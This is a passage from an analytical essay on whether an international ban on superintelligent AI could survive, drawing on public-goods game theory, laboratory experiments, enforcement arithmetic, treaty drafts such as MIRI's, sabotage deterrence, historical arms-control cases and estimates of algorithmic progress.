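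Experiments on contests give some reason to think that real developers could overshoot even this. People in laboratory contests often spend more than the theory predicts, partly because they value winning for its own sake. Executives and heads of state may value it in the same way, but that is conjecture.

Knowledge of how to align superintelligent AI is still an ordinary best-shot good, so developers have the usual reason to let someone else pay for it. The same company may therefore put too much effort into building the system and too little into making it safe. Safety work that also improves a product is an exception, because its developer gets part of the benefit. This gives Blomquist and colleagues' safety-capability paradox a commercial side, since companies have the most reason to fund alignment research that also helps them build stronger systems and the least reason to fund a test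 that could only delay a launch.

### Evidence from the laboratory

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compared the weakest-link, sum and best-shot rules in games that real people played for small sums of money. Theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. When they chose simultaneously, they still made some progress towards the best outcome. Contests between small groups show a similar pattern. Strong players contribute most of the effort when a group's performance depends on its best member, while almost nobody free-rides when it depends on its worst.

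The best-shot game is easy to analyse when players move in turn. In the asteroid example, the first country can do nothing, knowing that the second will then prefer giving up 4 to losing 10. The second country might threaten to refuse, but the threat is not credible if that country cares only about its own score. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* lists best-shot among three laboratory games where this simple theory, which assumes purely selfish players, fails. Perhaps some people would rather lose money than let others free-ride. Smaller developers or states might likewise reject an arrangement that leaves the leader with all the benefits, even if refusing hurts them.

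Free-riding is rare in weakest-link efforts, but groups can still do badly. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) is the standard demonstration. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of his own. Each player earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

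In groups of 14 to 16 people who played repeatedly, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Nobody in the large groups stood to gain from the collapse, and the rules were the same for everyone. One cautious player out of 15 is enough to make high effort a mistake for the other 14, and each of them knows it. For a ban, then, having more capable actors creates more chances for one to defect and gives each less reason to trust the rest.

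Some economists who have reviewed this literature think that it overemphasizes coordination failure, and that failure is probably the exception both in the laboratory and outside it. Van Huyck and colleagues' players could not talk to each other, but governments and companies can. An experiment in Vienna tested how much talking helps and what happens when nobody knows how much effort is enough.

The Vienna players were students in groups of ten, with 20 tokens each. Each token contributed paid a small return to the whole group, but if the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the threshold individually. Under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount, so some players could make up for others who gave less. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens per player, while others knew only that it was between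 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20. Before choosing, the players exchanged non-binding pledges. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Threshold per player | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did better than the others, because 15 was an obvious figure to settle on and nobody could free-ride. They did much worse when the threshold was uncertain. Average contributions hardly changed, but with the widest range of possible thresholds, 5% of the students gave nothing. With d = 0.05 and n = 10, (1 − d)ⁿ is about 0.6, so about 40% of groups of ten should contain at least one player who gives nothing. In fact, 40% of these groups had no chance of success because someone had contributed too little.

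Theory had predicted the opposite. For risk-neutral players who all do the same thing, the widest range eliminates every cooperative equilibrium under the sum rule but leaves many under the weakest link. Having many equilibria was apparently part of the problem, because ten people had to guess which one the others had in mind. The results for the sum rule are less secure. In earlier experiments with nearly the same game, the success rate fell from 80% to 7% when the threshold became uncertain, and players contributed only about half of what they had pledged. The Vienna comparisons also rest on about ten groups per condition.

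Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, likewise found that uncertainty generally does harm. All groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they did not know even the odds of each possible value. A ban on superintelligent AI would face this last kind of uncertainty, because it would probably have to limit something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a system, and nobody can give reliable odds on how much is too much. Each government would have to choose how strict to be without knowing whether the common standard was strict enough to be worth keeping.

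In Vienna, players did better after exchanging pledges than they had in an earlier round without communication or news of the result. When the threshold was known, the share of weakest-link groups that reached it rose from 30% to 90%, and about three-quarters of the players in those groups contributed exactly what they had pledged. With the widest range of thresholds, pledges raised the average chance of reaching the threshold from 2% to only 15%. The silent round always came first, so practice might account for some of the difference. Dannenberg and colleagues also found that groups coped better with uncertainty when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

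These experiments are good evidence about the effect of the rule, because the experimenters changed the rule and kept the people and the money much the same, but they are poor evidence about how often a state or company would defect. The Vienna players had equal endowments, risked €15 and could not gain a large sum by defecting. A state that defects might gain a military advantage, which suggests that states would do worse than the students. But a government can also inspect its rivals, punish them or pay them to cooperate, and it can take years over a decision that the students made in minutes, which suggests that states would do better. The experiments therefore support the claim that a weakest-link agreement is fragile in large groups and under uncertainty, but they do not supply a value for d.

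### Stopping if the others stop

In the prisoner's dilemma, promising to hold back only if the rival does is much safer than promising to hold back unconditionally, because the rival's best response to an unconditional promise is to build. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, work out what happens when players can bind themselves to such conditional promises. Each player chooses a reaction function, a complete rule for what to do given what the others do. An outcome is possible only if it is consistent with every player's rule.

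In the game above, at a risk of 6%, suppose both actors commit to the rule "I hold back if you hold back, and build if you build". Two outcomes are consistent with these commitments. Either both hold back and score 0, or both build and score −2.6. Both prefer the first. If one actor switches to "I build whatever you do", the other's rule requires it to build too, so the first actor's score falls from 0 to −2.6. The commitments therefore make mutual restraint an equilibrium without repeated play, in a game where defecting would otherwise raise an actor's score.

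The rule is also safe, because an actor that matches its rival never holds back alone and so never scores below −2.6. That is the best score either actor can guarantee itself without such commitments, which it does by building. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove more generally that if playing safe is an equilibrium of the original game, safe reaction functions can support any outcome that improves on it for everyone.

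For weakest-link games, they recommend that each player commit to matching the lowest contribution among the others. This addresses van Huyck and colleagues' problem, because a player can promise a 7 without the risk of being stuck at 7 while somebody else chooses 1. For ordinary public goods, where players gain by free-riding, they recommend matching the average of the others, rounded down. When the only choices are to hold back or to build, the two rules are the same. With five actors, if even one of the other four builds, the average rounds down to "build". Rounding up would commit each actor to hold back as long as at least one other does, which a defector could exploit.

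Gudmundsson and Hougaard would make such a promise binding with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter once they are running. Each player deposits money and a rule, and another program works out a consistent outcome and makes the payments. This is feasible for investments, where the network itself holds the money, but it is hard to apply to AI. A program cannot switch off a data centre that its owner controls, and it cannot detect a secret one. It could hold a deposit that an actor forfeits on proof of defection, but someone would have to supply the proof, and the deposit would have to be large compared with the prize.

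Timing is a more basic obstacle. The model assumes that players react to each other instantly, so a defector never benefits from being the only one building. If a real defector can finish before anyone notices, the others' promise to build in response will not deter it. A conditional commitment therefore works best early, when building is slow and visible and the other actors could still catch up.

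Gudmundsson and Hougaard also assume that players judge a set of rules by the best outcome consistent with it. But if all players have promised to match one another, they can keep that promise by all building as well as by all stopping. The experiments give reason to doubt that a large, nervous group would always settle on the better outcome on its own, so somebody has to propose a date for everyone to stop together.

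A promise to stop only if every capable actor stops protects the one who makes it, but among 20 actors a single refusal releases the other 19. A leading company could instead promise to stop if every developer within a year of it does the same. It would then need agreement from only a handful of rivals, and it could resume if a developer further back came too close. Such a promise requires little of the company until the others accept it, so on its own it is weak evidence of good intentions. It becomes stronger evidence if the company also says how rivals can check that it has stopped, and lets them try the checks before anyone has to stop.

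## How a defector breaks a ban and how enforcement stops one

To break a ban on superintelligent AI, an actor must complete five steps: decide to build it, obtain enough computing power, avoid detection, avoid being stopped, and finish a system dangerous enough to matter. The ban fails only if a single actor completes all five. If twenty governments tried and each failed at one step or another, the ban would still hold.

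The earlier formula put the whole sequence into d, including whatever enforcement achieved. To see how much enforcement matters, let d now stand for the yearly chance that an actor makes an attempt that would succeed if nobody interfered, and let e be the chance that other countries stop such an attempt. Each actor's yearly risk is then d(1 − e), and the ban survives T years with probability

(1 − d(1 − e))^(nT)

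Suppose an actor has a 5% chance each year of deciding to build, a 40% chance of then obtaining the computing power, and a 50% chance of being able to build a dangerous system with it. Multiplying these gives a d of 1%, the same figure as before. The table shows the chance that a ban lasts ten years.

| Share of attempts stopped (e) | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 13% |
| 50% | 78% | 37% |
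| 80% | 90% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% |

In this example, 20 actors would together decide to defect about ten times over the decade. If enforcement stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the ban has an 82% chance of surviving the decade. So the claim that any defector can undo a ban is too strong where enforcement works.

Stopping 90% of attempts is hard because other countries have to both notice an attempt in time and stop it. If they succeed at each step 95% of the time, e is about 90%. An actor may also build openly, in which case detection is certain and stopping the attempt depends on whether anyone is able and willing to intervene.

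The longer a secret project takes, the more likely other countries are to discover it. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it in any given month, a project that takes two years has an 8% chance of staying secret, while one that takes six months has a 53% chance. Restricting a defector's access to chips therefore helps even if it still gets some, because a project with fewer chips takes longer and gives inspectors more time to find it.

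The value of e will also differ between actors. Suppose enforcement stops 99% of attempts by 18 weaker actors but only half of those by two great powers. The ban then has an 89% chance of lasting ten years, and about 85% of the remaining risk comes from those two powers.

### Treaties that block the steps

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty meant to block every step after the decision to build. MIRI published the draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide unanimously.

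The draft limits the computation used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Signatories could not train anything with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor training above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

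These numbers are consistent. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), another proposal, equates 1,000 H100s with roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, 16 of them running continuously would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Somebody with 160 would need about ten weeks, but would have to hide ten times as many chips. The draft also has some margin for error, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and is not superintelligent. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

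Chips are easier to control than software because few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and would also have to find existing ones. Scher and colleagues consider finding them essential because the danger depends on the absolute number that go unmonitored, not their share of the total. Intelligence agencies would search for unmonitored chips using sales records, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers.

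Limits on chips would soon lose their effect if the methods for using them kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, one chip could do the work of 27, and a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be as useful as more than 400 chips today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. Suppose that 10% of attempts get past enforcement in the first year and that this share rises by ten percentage points a year, reaching 100% in the tenth. With 20 actors, the ban's chance of lasting the decade is then 33%, compared with 82% if the share stays at 10%.

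This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. It describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea but necessary here, and considers them enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and inspectors could interview them. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the scheme, since people can develop ideas without a data centre that satellites could detect. Inspectors would at least get a second chance to catch forbidden research when somebody used the results in a monitored training run.

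If inspectors found a violation, the response would escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facility. A signatory would have five days to answer an inquiry about its conduct. It could withdraw from the treaty only with 12 months' notice, during which the other signatories could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligent AI.

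Those rules would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Council must approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so either country could presumably block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having the two countries check on each other through their own intelligence operations. Either could also seize the monitored chips on its own territory and start training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a breakout might be quick, and that it would take perhaps a decade or more if the chips and chip factories were destroyed. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI. A ban that preserves more of AI's benefits therefore gives other countries less time to react.

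Aguirre would allow up to 10²⁷ FLOP in training, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, and would require reports above 10²⁵. He would also cap the speed at which a system may run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. Verification would rely mainly on security features in the chips. A chip might work only with a licence that its supplier renews every few weeks, or connect only to approved chips. It could also prove its location by replying to a signal. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

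A higher cap affects fewer companies and might be easier to negotiate. But it also lets developers get closer to superintelligence legally, so a defector has less left to do in secret. Aguirre admits that the caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty with no fixed limit. Government safety institutes would choose a level of computation above which they audit systems during development, and member states would have to pause any project whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. Any ban would therefore last only until the auditors were satisfied. This adds another way to fail, because a developer that obeys every rule could build a catastrophic system with the auditors' approval. Scholefield and colleagues concede that evaluations cannot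 currently certify that a system is safe.

| Proposal | Limit on training | Main methods of checking | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitoring above 10²² | Monitored sites, chip tracking, inspections, interviews with researchers | Denied AI chips; sanctions, then sabotage or force if they try to build |
| Aguirre | Nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP; reports above 10²⁵ | Security features in chips, cooperation from a few chip companies | Restricted through the hardware they buy |
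| Scholefield and colleagues | Set by safety institutes; pause if an audit finds unacceptable risk | Audits, reports from cloud companies, inspections | Encouraged to join by shared benefits and access to trade |

Countries can prepare to enforce a ban before they agree to one. Under the plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), they would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and would then use it for a "Halt" when they had the political will. Governments that doubt the danger might still want the Off Switch, since the same monitoring would help against terrorists. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a Halt, and high if governments mostly leave the companies alone or if the United States races to build superintelligence first. These ratings are their own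 judgements.

Countries that refuse to join are a problem for all of these proposals. According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. A separate MIRI post on countries outside the agreement lists subtler difficulties, such as researchers moving abroad and signatories secretly moving projects to countries without inspectors.

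The post proposes making it disadvantageous and largely futile to stay out. Members would get access to shared computing power for approved uses, while outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and face bans on the AI services they export. Article I of the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise reserves such chips for members. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, outsiders could hardly make the best chips themselves, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. MIRI still accepts that a pause cannot eliminate the risk unless it is global. Outsiders may be more likely to decide to build, but they would be much less likely to get the computing power.

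### Deterrence by sabotage

A state may not need a treaty to stop another's superintelligence project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the paper gives the basic reasoning. A state that builds superintelligent AI either keeps control of it and can then threaten its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to sabotage the project. If the state knows they are ready to do so, it may never start.

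The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. MAIM depends on acting before the rival finishes building superintelligence. The methods range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to bombing a data centre.

This changes how the efforts of separate countries combine. One successful saboteur is enough to stop a project, so prevention is no longer purely a weakest-link effort and becomes partly a best-shot one. If each of m states has an independent chance s of stopping a given attempt, then

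e = 1 − (1 − s)^m

With s at 50%, one saboteur state stops half of all attempts, two stop 75% and four stop 94%. For 20 actors with a d of 1%, the chance that the ban lasts ten years rises from 37% with one saboteur state to 61% with two and 88% with four. A new capable actor adds a possible defector, but it may also add a possible saboteur. In practice, extra saboteurs would help less than this, because they would often miss the same hidden projects and might leave the job to each other, as countries might if an asteroid had to be deflected.

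Iskander Rehman and colleagues question what the threat of sabotage adds. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is useful even against a state that isn't deterred, because it slows the project and forces the state to spend money on protecting it. In the formula, deterrence lowers d, and sabotage can raise e even if deterrence fails. However, a state that loses little by trying may try repeatedly, so e would have to be high.

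The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, since frightened states would consider attacking each other even if no one had named the practice. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses, discuss in advance what would provoke them, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. Their reply is fair if the alternative to MAIM is an unrestrained race, but weaker if the alternative is a verified treaty. They do argue, however, that the threat of sabotage would persuade reluctant states to accept verification. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under a regime of threatened sabotage and low under a Halt.

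*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if states learn to protect their projects against hackers and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Two nuclear powers could probably get through a cyberattack that destroys some training data without escalating, but they might not if a missile hit one of their data centres.

Rivals may also fail to see a project at all. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both that proposal and MAIM assume that other countries can observe dangerous progress and interrupt it early enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can at present, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Barnett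 and Scher agree that visibility is probably high now, but warn that it could change. They also point out that security must be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a system, but poor enough for rival states to observe and sabotage it.

Speed matters as much as secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, argues that this could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to act at an earlier stage, when the work is more ambiguous.

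Ambiguity makes mistakes more likely, and several critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that MAIM has no clear line that a state must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. For example, American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid.

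That example shows that vague threats can deter an attack, but not that a nervous government can tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one. The unilateralist's curse applies to saboteurs as well as builders. If each state has a 5% chance a year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one state and 19% with four. The arrangement that raises e from 50% to 94% also raises the risk of a needless attack. A joint body that examined the evidence first would reduce false alarms, but it would take time and could give the defector's friends a veto.

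Past cases show that one state can act alone, with mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 without needing any other country's agreement, but some historians argue that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret nuclear programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but the United States held back and China tested a bomb in 1964. A ban on superintelligent AI would most need the threat of sabotage against strong opponents, and the strength of that threat depends on a state's willingness to carry it out.

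### What earlier agreements required

Smallpox eradication had to succeed everywhere, because one remaining outbreak could have spread the disease around the world again. It did not need equal effort from every country, though, because the World Health Organization and other countries provided vaccine, money and staff when poorer governments could not do the work alone. Health workers also found that they could trace each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of vaccinating everybody. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Outsiders can thus strengthen a weakest link, and rich countries could do this for a ban by paying for inspectors in countries that cannot afford them.

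The comparison favours a ban in that eradication worked by catching every outbreak quickly, much as enforcement would have to catch every project. But it is misleading because no government stood to gain from letting smallpox circulate among its own people. The record is worse where governments had something to gain. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological programme was only when its scientists began to defect in 1989.

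The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relied heavily on trade to get countries to join. Members could not trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and customers. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Restrictions on AI chips would use the same method, which may suit chips well because so few companies make them.

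The Montreal Protocol can tolerate some cheating because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of chemicals released. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty still worked, even though the cheating was detected years late. A ban on superintelligent AI might not survive one such delay. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that trade measures can get countries to join a treaty, but it provides little evidence about whether enforcers can catch the last secret violator in time.

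Nuclear non-proliferation has never had universal compliance, but no single breach has ended it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and India, which had not signed it, tested a nuclear device in 1974. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in the 1960s. Alliances, help with civilian nuclear power, inspections and sanctions persuaded most other states not to acquire them.

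MIRI uses North Korea and Iran to show what a coalition can do to countries that pursue a forbidden technology. Most of the world imposed severe sanctions on North Korea, and other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. However, other countries detected and punished North Korea's programme but did not stop it, partly because North Korea could have retaliated by doing terrible damage to Seoul. Under a ban on superintelligent AI, punishing a violator would be worthless if its system had already escaped control.

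### Where governments stand in late 2026

No treaty of this kind was in force in early October 2026. The two leading countries came closest to joint action after a summit between President Trump and President Xi. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

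MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route to a treaty. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips and research. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage. It could make a mistaken attack less likely, because a government that saw something alarming could ask the other about it. But a channel does not stop either country from building anything, and neither side can use it to verify how many chips the other has.

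Inside the United States, the government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it has no legal force. Auditors might notice a dangerous project before the government would, which could help with detection if they were free to report it. But the accord doesn't oblige any company to stop, and on the same day Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

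Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may act only after AI has caused concrete harm. Governments could make some useful preparations without committing to a ban. The United States and China could each count the advanced chips on their territory and test ways to verify how data centres use them. If they waited until after a disaster, they would have to find the chips and agree on the rules at the same time, probably while each suspected the other of building in secret.

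## How many actors could break a ban

The number of capable actors, n, matters as much as the number of years in the formula for a ban's survival, but the values used so far, 5 and 20, were invented. The actual number today may be zero, because nobody has shown that they could build superintelligent AI. The closest substitute is the number of actors who can build systems near the current frontier, since they would probably be the first to build superintelligent AI.

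To break a ban, an actor needs AI chips, algorithms and training data, skilled researchers, and the money to pay for them. It can rent chips from companies, hire researchers away from other employers, and find many algorithms in published papers. Skills are also spreading to more countries. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford's latest AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and that Switzerland had the most AI researchers and developers per head.

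Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gets the result of that training without paying for it. Under a ban there would be no superintelligent system to steal, but a thief could take the best existing model and train it further in secret.

### Companies and the states that could stop them

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

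| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Four Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, have models not far behind the American ones on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which brings the count to nine. Amazon and Microsoft would make it eleven. Both own enormous numbers of chips and have their own AI laboratories, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Google's and Meta's laboratories as apparently much more advanced. The count is therefore about ten companies.

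Some AI developers could not break a ban without help from the companies that rent them chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents most of its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google. If these suppliers cut them off, the two developers would have researchers and algorithms but very little computing power for training.

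Governments could stop all of these companies, and only two governments matter much at present. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the United States' share of frontier computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. The chart is a bank's rough summary, but Poleg also finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models.

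One of the main arguments that a ban is feasible relies on counting states instead of companies. The table shows how much this can help, assuming each company and each state has a 1% chance per year of making an attempt that would succeed unless stopped.

| Who can defect | Chance that the ban lasts ten years |
|---|---|
| Ten companies that no state restrains | 37% |
| Two states, which also stop 90% of attempts by the ten companies | 74% |
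| Two states, which stop every attempt by a company | 82% |

The argument is weaker if governments themselves want to build superintelligent AI. A state has a military reason to start and can use its intelligence services to hide the project. If each state's yearly risk is 3% instead of 1%, the 82% in the last row falls to 54%. The argument also assumes that each government is willing to stop its own companies, and the White House accord of September 2026 does not commit the United States to doing that.

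Inspectors might not know how many chips a country has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using.

Other countries have only about a tenth of frontier computing power, but even a small share is now a large amount. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that is 171,000, more than the roughly 103,000 OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The five developers in the first table together use a little over a third of the total, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reaches the same conclusion about the top laboratories. Much of the remaining computing power is used to recommend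 videos, select advertisements or serve cloud customers, and its owners could put it to other uses.

If we count states, n is two today, or perhaps five if we include a few others that could buy enough chips and hire enough people. Five is a judgement, because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligent AI would take.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The number of actors able to break a ban will probably rise, because a system of any given ability gets cheaper to build each year. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train today and computing power gets 30% cheaper annually. After three years, training an equally capable system would cost $343 million. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed by a factor of six each year, the cost would fall to about $1.6 million, which many more organisations could afford.

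Algorithms thus matter far more than chip prices in this example, but researchers disagree widely about how fast they improve. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, reviews the earlier estimates. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that algorithmic progress doubled the effective value of computation every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about nine months in 2022, and a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho estimated eight months for language models. Doubling every eight months is close to the factor of three a year that Scher and colleagues cite in support of their draft treaty.

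That paper covered only the first stage of training and stopped at 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought in newer models. Since old and new models rarely take the same tests, the team first had to put them all on one scale. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and fitted this assumption to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They then related capability to computation:

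C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is the computation used to train it. The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, because members of a family share the same methods. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from computation alone, a developer would need about six times as much computation (e^(0.297/0.168)). The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls to about a sixth each year.

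This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The three families separately imply factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The central estimate rises to 9 if we follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

A second estimate, from December 2025, is higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, published by MIRI, estimates how fast the computation needed to reach a given score on an index of ten tests has fallen. For each score, the author found the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them and fitted a line through them. The weighted average across scores was a nearly 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

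The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, so the method is clearly very sensitive to a few models. One reader suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high figures. When the author removed them, the average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the objection. Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and recent "reasoning" models need less training for a given score partly because they do more computation each time somebody uses them. The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

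Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method and got factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. They put these results in an appendix because they considered them less reliable. MIRI's author replies that the method at least uses more models than the 12 that determine k. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter that reviews the whole literature, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

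The practical difference is large. Suppose training a superintelligent AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms, and a ban forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft does. The table shows how long algorithmic progress would take to bring the requirement down to the limit.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years from 10²⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | 3 | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 5.1 |
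| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 | 4.0 |
| MIRI's post, overall estimate | 20 | 3.1 |
| MIRI's post, weighted average | 60 | 2.2 |

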